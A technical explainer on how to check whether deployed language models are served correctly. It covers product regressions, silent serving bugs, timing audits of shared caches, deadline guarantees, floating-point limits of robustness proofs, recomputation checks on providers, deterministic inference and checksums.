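Users complained again in early 2026, this time about Claude Code. According to Fortune (2026), some cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The inference layer, which runs the model, was unaffected.

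- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results, which it considered an acceptable price. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced software to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn. The model increasingly lacked any record of why it had acted as it had, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
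- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the line on 20 April.

Evaluations did not reproduce these problems at first either. The deletion bug had also passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic calls resumed sessions a corner case, but they are normal for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about the postmortem, the programmer Willison (2026) estimates spending more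 time in resumed sessions than in new ones.

In both 2025 and 2026, several changes affected different groups of users at different times, and together they looked like a general, irregular decline. The 2025 causes were in the serving stack. In 2026 the serving stack worked correctly, but the product gave the model worse instructions, less of its earlier reasoning, or less time to think. Users could tell that something was wrong, but nobody could tell from their complaints which layer was responsible.

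OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding agent, Codex. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that an investigation found no single large cause, but several small ones in different layers. One was a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions and made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence. Together, the three investigations show how different faults can have similar symptoms:

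| What users saw | Cause in one case | Cause in another |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign words in an English answer | Claude, 2025: faulty optimization on TPU servers | Codex, 2025: bug in constrained sampling |
| Worse work in long or resumed sessions | Claude Code, 2026: deletion of earlier reasoning | Codex, 2025: repeated replacement of the conversation with a summary |
| Generally weaker answers | Claude, 2025: requests sent to the wrong servers | Claude Code, 2026: lower default reasoning effort |

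OpenAI's engineers could not locate the causes from the answers alone. They linked users' reports to the exact hardware that had produced the answers, and removed more than 60 optional settings to leave fewer possible explanations. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware separately, found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and stopped using it. These evaluations were still behavioural tests, but they could narrow down the cause because the engineers knew which hardware they were testing.

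Kübler and colleagues narrowed down a fault in a similar way. Their 70-billion-parameter model scored 57.2% in its original form but only 17.7% with 4-bit weights in vLLM. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same 4-bit weights in a different serving program, which suggests that a bug in vLLM, rather than the quantization, caused most of the drop.

### Comparing internal states with a reference

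In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of search by comparing values inside the model as well as its answers. They first collected 90 silent errors, faults that worsen the output without an error message, from public bug reports for the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. In the 70 cases that developers had closed, the most common symptom was lower benchmark accuracy. Of the causes, 30.6% lay in the serving framework, 25.5% in the implementation of the model, 24.5% in kernels, and 19.4% in numerical precision alone. If all four kinds of cause lower accuracy equally often, an engineer who knows only that accuracy has fallen and blames the serving framework will be right less than a third of the time.

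In one case, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a benchmark fell by nearly 30% when it ran in vLLM. When asked for the cost of a food order, the model answered $100 instead of $29. Developers took three months to find the cause. Only some of the model's attention layers are supposed to be limited to recent tokens, but vLLM limited all of them.

Ekka searches for such a fault in four steps:

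1. It runs the same prompt in the suspect program and in a trusted reference program, and records the output of each component.
2. An AI agent works out which components correspond. Programs divide the work differently, so the agent also writes code to put the outputs into comparable form.
3. For each pair of components, Ekka calculates an error ratio R.
4. It looks for the earliest component from which the ratio stays high, because later components inherit the error.

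The ratio is

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

Here X_T is the suspect program's output, X_R is the reference program's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference program's output at full precision, such as FP32. The double bars denote the overall size of a difference, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The denominator is therefore the error that ordinary rounding causes in a correct program. A ratio near 1 means that rounding alone could explain the suspect program's distance from the full-precision result.

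Gu and colleagues illustrate this with the Gemma fault:

| Component, in order of execution | Error ratio |
|---|---|
| Multiplication that prepares the inputs to attention | 0.83 |
| Normalization of the queries | 1.05 |
| Normalization of the keys | 1.02 |
| Attention | 12.78 |
| Multiplication that follows attention | 15.23 |

The last component has the highest ratio, but the error begins one step earlier, in the attention operation.

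This ratio separates faulty components from correct ones much more clearly than benchmark scores do. In tests on three models, 99% of correct components had ratios of at most 1.41. The faulty components in nine real bugs had ratios from 3.13 to about 1,094. Ekka uses 1.5 as its threshold.

Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real bugs, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. Ekka diagnosed 80% at the first attempt and 88% within five attempts, at an average cost of about $30 per case. Two general-purpose coding agents using the same model diagnosed about 52% and 46% at the first attempt. A diagnosis counted as correct if the faulty component was among three suspects, so an engineer may still have to check which one is at fault. Gu and colleagues report that with a weaker model, Ekka's first-attempt success rate fell from 84% to 67% on what appears to be a nine-bug subset.

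Within a month, Ekka also diagnosed four errors in open bug reports, and developers confirmed all four. One was a missing start-of-text token. Another was a wrong normalization step in an image model, which garbled the writing in pictures. One of the four, a kernel fault, is also among the 17 test cases.

The 80% applies to reproducible bugs. Gu and colleagues left out cases that needed hardware they did not have, models too large for their machines, or very specific concurrency or length conditions. They consider Ekka less suitable for concurrency bugs, defective hardware and faults in how requests are coordinated. Ekka also requires a trusted reference program and access to the model's internal values, which customers of a closed service do not have.

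Ekka would probably not have found Anthropic's routing error, because the fault was not in any component of the model. The top-k fault would also have been hard to find, because its behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools, and recording the internal values might have changed it too. For the 2026 complaints, such a comparison should have found no divergence, which would have been a good reason to look for the cause in the product instead.

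## What can response times show, and can tests certify a deadline?

Customers of a closed service can't inspect a model's internal values, but they can time its answers as well as read them. Response time can vary independently of the text. For example, a fault could delay every answer by a second without changing the wording.

### Where the time goes

The time between sending a request and receiving the last token is roughly

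T ≈ network delay + queueing + prompt processing + output tokens × time per token

In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the last two terms for the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B. On one A100, a chat request with a 64-token prompt and a 128-token answer took about 5.8 seconds, with only 0.05 seconds spent processing the prompt. A summary request with a 4,096-token prompt and a 16-token answer took about two seconds, with 1.24 seconds spent processing the prompt.

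Prompt processing speed depends mainly on how fast the chip calculates, because the chip handles all the prompt's tokens at once. Generation speed depends more on memory speed, because the chip has to read the weights and the stored attention results again for every new token. Wang and colleagues also found that prompt processing time rises almost linearly with the number of tokens whose results are not already cached. If a cache had held 95% of the 4,096-token prompt, the 1.24 seconds would have shrunk to roughly 0.06, plus fixed overhead.

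Response times also depend on load. A server that processes more requests together produces more tokens per second in total, up to a point, but each customer waits longer for the next token. Heavy load can therefore change an answer's timing as well as the rounding in its computation.

### How timing exposed shared caches

Caching speeds up replies enough to be detectable from outside. If a provider shares one cache among all its customers, an unusually fast reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024 in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*.

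Their null hypothesis was that a prompt sent by one user has no effect on the response time for another. The test compares two procedures:

1. To produce a cache miss, the auditor sends 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which nobody else is likely to have sent.
2. To try for a cache hit, one account sends such a prompt up to 25 times, and another account then sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending.
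3. The auditor limits each answer to one token, so the response time contains almost no generation, and collects 250 timings of each kind in random order.
4. A one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets. Its statistic is the largest amount, over all cut-off times, by which the share of replies already received is higher for the attempted hits.

Gu and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis only at a significance level of 10⁻⁸. With 250 timings of each kind, this requires the shares of timings below some cut-off to differ by about 27 percentage points. A test with 25 preliminary requests per timing cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat services.

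Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all customers on at least one service: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did so for an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organization, as their documentation stated. After the researchers reported the results privately, at least five providers made changes.

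Gu and colleagues also concluded from the timings that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chat models. OpenAI had not disclosed this. The timings indicated that the cache reused results for the beginning of a prompt when the ending changed, which is possible only if earlier tokens do not depend on later ones.

When Gu and colleagues repeated a prompt, the numbers in the fast replies differed from those in most of the normal ones by about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per coordinate. The researchers suggest that OpenAI stored the cached results at lower precision. Some unusually slow replies contained a third set of numbers, perhaps because a different GPU model had computed them. Neither explanation is certain, but only the timings gave a reason to link one set of numbers to the cache.

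A negative result is much weaker evidence. Gu and colleagues found no significant timing difference on DeepSeek's service, even though the cached-token counts in its replies showed that their procedure had produced cache hits. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the signal's strength depends on the length of the shared text, model size, load and hardware. Providers can also hide a cache by delaying fast replies until they look like cache misses, which still saves computation. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence that disguises the timing only when someone appears to be probing the cache. *KeyPooling* (2026), a later study of services that relay requests, avoids noisy timings by using the cached-token counts that providers report, but an auditor then has to trust those counts.

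### Why speed alone identifies a chip poorly

The caching audit works because it compares two kinds of request to the same service. The auditor doesn't need to know the chip, the load or the network delay, since these affect both kinds alike. Someone trying to identify the chip has to interpret the response time itself, which depends on all three.

The same chips can run the same model at quite different speeds. Wang and colleagues split Qwen2.5-32B across A100s in several ways. The table gives the total time divided by the number of output tokens.

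| Arrangement | Chat (ms per token) | Summary (ms per token) |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 45 | 122 |
| Two GPUs, splitting each multiplication | 49 | 89 |
| Four GPUs, splitting each multiplication | 54 | 114 |
| Four GPUs, each with different model layers | 54 | 135 |

Different chips can also produce the same speed. If reading the weights from memory takes most of the time, a 16-bit model on one chip and an 8-bit version on a chip with half the memory bandwidth will generate tokens at about the same rate. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) predicts the time between tokens for 42 models on eight GPUs, but needs the specifications of both the model and the GPU. Its median error for server workloads was at most 8.5%, so even someone who knows the model would have trouble telling apart GPUs whose speeds differ by less than that. The same problem arises when inferring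 a hidden model's architecture from its speed. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) has to treat separately the case where the attacker's hardware differs from the provider's.

Fast responses can still disprove a provider's claim about its system, because a provider can delay its answers but can't produce them sooner than its hardware allows. If a service generates tokens faster than the claimed model could on the claimed chip, some part of the claim is false, though the provider may be using a smaller model rather than a different chip.

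Timing reveals far more when the tester can run code directly on the chip. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, a 2026 study, measured how long each group of cores on two L40 GPUs took to reach the shared cache. The averages were almost the same, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the core groups distinguished the two cards every time. Output bits cannot identify an individual card this way. However, the study compared only two L40s, and a customer who can only send prompts cannot make this measurement.

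### The longest time observed and the longest time possible

For a robot or a medical device, a correct answer that arrives too late can be useless. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran an image classifier with a 100-millisecond deadline on the ordinary processor of a small NVIDIA computer, while varying the load on the rest of the machine.

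| Load | Mean time (ms) | Time within which 99% of runs finished (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| Processor at 25% | 33.4 | 111.4 |
| Processor at 75% | 73.7 | 122.1 |
| Processor, memory, wireless and disk together | 104.0 | 165.1 |

The outputs showed no measurable change over 30,000 runs, so the classifier would have passed an accuracy test in every row. At 25% load, the mean time also looked safe, although more than 1% of runs were late. On the same computer's GPU, which used different software and a shorter number format, the classifier stayed below 11 milliseconds under the same combined load.

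A tester who times the answers will notice late ones, but only those that occur during the test. In *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem*, Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues (2008) distinguish the longest observed running time from the longest possible one, called the worst-case execution time. Measuring complete runs normally underestimates the worst case, because the tests are unlikely to include the slowest combination of input and machine state.

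Static timing analysis seeks an upper bound without running the program. An analysis tool works out which paths the compiled program could take and how often each loop could repeat. Using a model of the processor, it then calculates a maximum time tᵢ for each block of instructions. If block i runs xᵢ times, the bound is the largest value of

x₁t₁ + x₂t₂ + … + xₙtₙ

that the program's structure permits. The result is a guarantee if the processor model is correct, but it may be much longer than any real run. Suppose a loop repeats 100 times, taking 10 microseconds on the first pass, when its data is not yet in the cache, and 5 on each later pass. The true total is 505 microseconds. An analysis that assumes 10 for every pass gives 1,000.

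Assuming the worst at every step is not always safe. On one Motorola processor, a cache miss could make the whole program finish sooner, because it kept the processor from fetching instructions down a wrong path, which would have taken longer. Wilhelm and colleagues call such effects timing anomalies. They add that manufacturers rarely disclose enough about a processor for anyone to validate a timing model. The tools they surveyed handled only single processors and, in most cases, tasks that ran without interruption.

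GPUs make the analysis even harder. *DARIS* (2025), which presents a scheduler for GPU tasks with deadlines, notes that the partly undocumented architecture makes timing hard to predict, and that worst-case methods often sacrifice throughput or give overly pessimistic estimates. Tasks on one GPU can slow each other down even when each has its own cores, because they still share a cache and the path to memory (*PairSight*, 2026).

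Part of the variation comes from the CPU, which sends the GPU its work. Interrupts, the operating system's scheduling and calls to the GPU's driver can all delay the next step. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues at NVIDIA moved the whole processing loop of a camera system onto the GPU (*GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, 2026), and the variation in software processing time fell from 1.70 to 0.01 milliseconds. This is a large improvement, but measuring it does not prove an upper bound.

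A language model generates tokens in a loop until it produces one that ends the answer, so the length of the loop isn't known in advance. An engineer can bound the loop with a token limit. At 45 milliseconds per token, a limit of 1,000 tokens allows 45 seconds of generation, even if a typical answer takes six seconds. A lower limit makes an earlier deadline possible but cuts off some answers. On a shared service, queueing time also has no upper bound unless the provider limits how many requests it accepts.

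### What 1,000 punctual answers show

Most online services do not need a guarantee for every request, so a statistical claim may be enough. If a tester sends 1,000 independent requests and all of them finish within 800 milliseconds, the tester can use the rule of three to state with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of such requests are late. The bound needs no correction for hidden failures, because the tester sees every late answer. But a service with a million requests a day could still have 3,000 late ones, and the test does not bound how late they are.

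The requests also have to be independent. If the tester sends them in ten bursts of 100, all the requests in a burst may wait in the same queue, and the test may amount to only ten trials.

The bound holds only under the load used in the test. Swami's results show how little a test on an idle machine can reveal about a busy one. Spreading the requests over several weeks helps, but the result is then an average over those weeks. Suppose a service is overloaded 1% of the time, and 20% of requests are late during those periods and none are late otherwise. Overall, 0.2% are late, and a test of 1,000 requests at random times has a 13.5% chance of finding none. That result would be correct about the average but badly misleading about the busy periods. A tester who cares about the busy periods has to test during them or create the load deliberately.

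### How time and memory limits change scores

Timing can also affect what a test of ability measures. Many evaluations of agents stop after a fixed time, so a slow system can fail a task it would have solved with more time.

Memory limits have a similar effect. In Anthropic's study of infrastructure noise, raising the limits to three times the benchmark's specification mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell by about two-thirds, but the change in score was within the noise, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits entirely lowered the error rate by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost four more, because the agent could now use methods that needed more memory. In one statistics task, some models first installed a large set of software libraries and, under strict limits, ran out of memory before writing any of the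 solution. Others avoided this by writing the mathematics themselves. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much raised the score by only 1.54 points.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the same benchmark. More than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. The share varied with the harness (the software that gives a model its tools), from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code.

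Under the normal time limit, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex harness than with Terminus-2. Allowing up to 32 times that limit closed most of the gap. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to five. The harnesses therefore differed mainly in speed. Some tasks remained unsolved even though few attempts still timed out, so lack of time does not explain those failures.

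A faster AI chip may speed up an agent less than expected. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), running tools took between 54% and 73% of the total time, depending on the model. The computer that runs the agent's programs can therefore affect the score as much as the chip that runs the model.

Leaving out the attempts that timed out doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining tasks may be easier. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) gives no credit for timed-out attempts, but also reports results for tasks that a model finished in time under every setting compared. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 77.4% of 31 such tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.7% of seven.

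*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes reporting speed separately from success. For a button that disappears after a while, one measure is the fraction of chances to act that remained when the agent acted. If the button stays available for ten steps and the agent clicks it on the fourth, the score is (10 − 4 + 1)/10, or 0.7, whatever the hardware. Real deadlines are in seconds, so the paper also proposes that evaluators state the hardware and plot the success rate against the time allowed. The curve would rise for an agent that was merely too slow and stay flat for one that could not do the tasks.

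## What evidence beyond behaviour would support the claim?

Even a thorough test of answers and response times cannot identify an individual chip, rule out rare hardware errors or cover conditions the tester never tried. Engineers can add mathematical proofs, recomputation on a trusted system, checks built into the arithmetic, and records signed by the hardware. These support some claims much better than a behavioural test, but each relies on assumptions that need separate justification.

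### Proofs about networks

Researchers can prove some properties of small neural networks. The usual one is robustness, which means that if a network recognises an image as a 7, it also recognises every image within a stated distance ε of it as a 7. A program called a verifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all these images at once. If the bounds show that the score for 7 is always highest, the verifier has proved robustness for all of them, which is far more images than anyone could test.

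Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed system can return. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

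Interval arithmetic, a common verification method, shows how this happens. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and after each operation it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. Suppose a verifier adds 0.1, 1e20 and −1e20. If it cancels the two large numbers first, both bounds are 0.1, the correct answer. A chip that starts by adding 0.1 to 1e20 returns 0, which lies outside those bounds. If the verifier followed the chip's order, its bounds would be 0 and 16,384, which contain both results but are too wide to prove much.

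A practically sound verifier has to know the order of addition or allow for every possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is computationally intractable in general. They show that someone can build a network that behaves differently in different numerical environments, and none of the ten verifier configurations they tested detected all such networks. They do not offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect one to need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed and known order of operations.

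Rounding can even break a property of a single function. SoftSign, which some networks apply to intermediate values, divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, a larger x always gives a larger result. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a counterexample in FP32:

SoftSign(15) = 0.9375

SoftSign(15.00000286) = 0.93749994

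In the second line, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but FP32 numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the chip rounds it up to 16.00000381. The rounded denominator has grown proportionally more than the numerator, so the result falls. If a proof relies on SoftSign never decreasing, its conclusion may be false for the deployed network.

One alternative is to verify the program code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, an incorrect one for 3%, and none for the rest, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong.

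### What it costs to include rounding in a proof

A more successful approach keeps the proof about real numbers and adds a separate bound on the rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, starts from a simple check. Let m be the margin, the winning class's score minus a competitor's, and let L be a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input changes. The network is robust within distance ε if, for every competitor,

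m > L · ε

With a margin of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the winner stays ahead. L usually overstates the real change, but the resulting slack may not be enough to absorb rounding errors.

A robustness certificate can be false for the network as it runs in floating point, even if the certifier uses exact arithmetic and its code is formally verified. Murray examined such a certifier on three image classifiers. For each classifier, a search produced 30 false certificates, in which the FP32 network gave different labels to two inputs within the certified distance. These distances were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances researchers normally use, such as 0.3, Murray found no false certificates for ordinary models.

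Murray deliberately altered a model's weights so that rounding errors grew. Its accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For similarly altered versions of the other two models, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false. Neither the accuracy test nor the real-number proof distinguished the altered models from ordinary ones.

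Raising L would not solve the problem, because rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. Murray instead subtracts two error bounds:

m − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

Here m is the margin that the deployed network computes. E₁ bounds the rounding error at the tested image, and E₂ bounds it at any other image within distance ε. The argument uses E₁ to go from the computed margin to the exact one, moves to the other image in exact arithmetic, and then uses E₂ to return to the computed margin there. Murray calculates the bounds layer by layer. Each layer amplifies the error it receives and adds some of its own.

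The next table gives the percentage of test inputs that the certifier approved. For the last column, Murray narrowed the bounds by also running the network in FP64.

| Task | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With FP64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| EMNIST ByClass (62 characters) | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
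| EMNIST Balanced (47 characters) | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

The penalty is modest except for CIFAR-10, whose inputs are much larger relative to the change that the certificate allows. Larger inputs bring larger rounding errors. Network size does not explain the exception, since the ByClass network has the same architecture.

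Murray's bounds hold for every order of addition, which removes one of the obstacles Szász and colleagues describe. They still assume that each operation rounds to the nearest number in the stated format. Tensor cores cut off digits instead, so their multiplications would need a different error model. Murray verified the mathematics with a proof checker, but not the Python program that issues the certificates.

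The formats that language models use are a more serious obstacle. For a sum of n products, the error bound, relative to the sum of the products' absolute values, is (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, where u is the format's largest relative rounding error. With 3,072 products, the bound is 0.02% in FP32, 350% in FP16 and about 160,000 times that sum in BF16. Real errors are far smaller, partly because kernels usually keep running totals in a higher-precision format, but the bound has to cover the worst case. Murray's certifier approved nothing in FP16.

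### Recomputing an answer with the same random numbers

Evidence about a large language model has to come from actual runs. A reference run is one option, but an auditor who repeats a request at a temperature above zero normally gets a different answer. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of this variation by fixing the random numbers. Their method, whose name stands for "divergence from reference", works as follows:

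1. The provider and the verifier (here the person checking the provider) agree on the model, number format, sampling settings and random seed. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and taking the largest total. The seed fixes this noise.
2. The provider generates an answer in the usual way.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the logits at every position, and this is often three to five times as fast per token as generating the answer.
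4. At each position, the verifier adds the same noise and finds the token that the trusted copy would have chosen. The score is that token's total minus the total for the provider's token, so it is zero when the tokens agree.
5. The verifier caps very large scores, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

In the recipe example, "eggs" has a log-probability of −0.693 and "butter" −0.695. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives noise of 0.3 for "eggs" and 0.9 for "butter". The totals are −0.393 and 0.205, so the trusted copy outputs "butter". If the provider's answer contains "eggs", the score is about 0.6. Ordinary rounding rarely causes such a score, because it changes the output only when two totals are almost equal. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched.

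Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within about 300 tokens. They needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect that attention results were stored in FP8. They report that a few thousand tokens are also enough to detect 8-bit quantization, which tests on samples of text had mostly missed.

The method can also expose software faults. In one experiment, the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the leading candidates. The scores revealed this fault for Llama 3.1 8B after a modest number of tokens. Averaging the scores is much less suited to finding a defective chip that spoils one token in a million.

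The threshold depends on which systems count as honest. For one mixture-of-experts model, the scores varied more when the verifier accepted both A100 and H200 GPUs, and a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect. A different serving program, running the same model at the claimed precision, deviated about as much as FP8 storage did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline but say users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable. A pass therefore supports a claim about the weights and settings within a chosen tolerance, but it is not evidence for a particular GPU if the threshold deliberately allows for several.

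Providers can make the check far more sensitive by also sending compressed values from inside the model. Two tokens were then enough to detect 4-bit weights, and about 4 to 20 were enough to detect FP8 storage. But these values only show that the claimed model could process the text. A provider could produce the text another way and run the claimed model on it afterwards, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both checks.

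All of this requires the weights, which customers of closed models do not have. The provider also has to let customers set the seed. Requests at temperature zero do not require a seed, but a dishonest provider could use the genuine model only for those requests.

Other methods also separate rounding from alteration. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each type of operation, based on IEEE 754 and measured errors, and narrows a dispute to a single operation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far a run departs from an idealised full-precision computation. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) emulates a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly, so an auditor who knows the GPU type needs no tolerance for those operations.

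### Making every correct run identical

Tolerances also let small faults go undetected. A provider can avoid needing tolerances by making every correct run return the same bits, but batch-invariant kernels achieve this only while the division of work among GPUs stays the same. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with three batch sizes and with each multiplication divided among one, two, four or eight GPUs. On competition mathematics problems, these 12 configurations gave 12 different answers per problem. With batch-invariant kernels, they still gave 7.9 on average.

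Their solution is to add partial sums in a fixed tree. Suppose a multiplication produces eight partial sums, a to h. Every configuration calculates

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

One GPU can do all the additions, two can each take one half, or four can each take one pair. The additions and their rounding stay the same, and all 12 configurations gave identical answers. On four GPUs, this took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary inference.

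*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington that makes output repeatable only for selected requests. The system generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels but does not release them immediately. After a fixed number of tokens, it recomputes them together in a batch of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. It releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it uses the recomputed token, discards the tokens after it and continues from there.

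This works because mismatches are rare. In the worst of eight workloads, when every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 recomputed 11% of the tokens. It helps most when few requests have to be repeatable. With 11 requests running at once, the ordinary server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of those requests had to be repeatable, the server's own deterministic mode slowed all of them and the total fell to 415 tokens per second, compared with 911 for LLM-42.

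Google's engineers needed identical bits for reinforcement learning, in which one program generates answers with the model and another uses them to adjust the model's weights. Rounding can make the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token, which can destabilise training. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, made the two programs' log-probabilities identical to the last bit on 64 TPU chips. Their kernels add within each chip in a fixed order. The chips then exchange their partial sums, and each chip adds them in the same order.

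Engineers also compare three computations: generating the tokens one at a time, processing the finished text in the serving program, and processing it in the training program. If the results of the first two differ, the fault is in the serving program. If those agree but the third differs, the engineers look at the boundary between the two programs.

Identical results can still be wrong. LLM-42 guarantees only that the output is the same across runs. With the Gemma 3 bug in vLLM, for example, repeatable kernels would have produced the same wrong answers every time. Google's training program reuses the serving program's kernels, so a bug in a shared kernel could affect both programs equally and not show up when their results are compared. A comparison with a separately written program can expose such a bug, but the two programs will normally round differently, so the engineer again has to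 decide how much difference to tolerate.

### Running a calculation twice

Repeatability is more useful for detecting faulty hardware, because any difference between two runs of a repeatable calculation is an error. Repeating the calculation on the same chip exposes temporary disturbances, but a lasting defect may give the same wrong result twice. Running it on a second chip of the same model will usually expose the defect, but not a design error that both chips share.

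Repeating everything doubles the computation, but a provider can repeat a random sample. If it repeats a share s of all answers, and a defective chip has spoiled k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a provider repeats a random 1% of answers and a faulty chip has spoiled 300, the chance that the sample includes at least one spoiled answer is 95%. If the chip has spoiled only one answer, the chance is 1%. Sampling is a reasonable way to find chips that fail often, but it offers little protection against a single harmful error. It works better when the provider compares log-probabilities or intermediate values instead of text, because some errors change those values without changing the text.

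### Checksums

A checksum detects some errors without repeating the whole calculation. To check a matrix product C = A × B, the chip adds up each row of C, then multiplies A by the row sums of B. In exact arithmetic, the two results agree. For example:

| A | B | C = A × B | Row sums of C | Row sums of B | A × row sums of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 | 41 | 11 | 41 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 | 93 | 15 | 93 |

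If the chip returned 54 instead of 50, the second row sum of C would be 97 and the check would fail. For large square matrices, the check adds very little arithmetic. But Huang and colleagues point out that checksums also require extra memory access, that memory access already limits the speed of language models, and that adding checksums to every kernel would take a lot of work. They suggest protecting only selected layers.

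Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the check needs a threshold. The usual formula works only if the number of products in each sum times the format's rounding unit is at most 0.01. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) puts this value at about 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in BF16 for sums of 4,096 products. Khosla therefore measured the differences in 20,000 correct BF16 multiplications on one GPU and extrapolated a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. A model that performs 200 such multiplications in a pass would still raise a false alarm about every 5,000 passes, so each alarm needs a second check.

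Khosla then flipped bits in the results:

| Flipped bit | Detected |
|---|---|
| One exponent bit | 304 of 400 |
| The sign bit | 155 of 200 |
| One or more of the last three bits of the significand | 0 of 600 |

The 76% for exponent bits missed the 90% target that Khosla set before collecting data. The check detects an error only if the error is large compared with the row it belongs to. Many of the missed errors may be harmless, but a passing checksum does not show that the result is correct.

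Real faults have been harder to detect than these artificial ones. Khosla reports that in Ma and colleagues' study, an FP32 checksum missed the corruption on 14 of 15 defective machines because the errors were small relative to the matrices. The machines had already failed the cloud provider's tests, so a clean checksum is weak evidence that a chip is healthy.

### Cryptographic proofs of a computation

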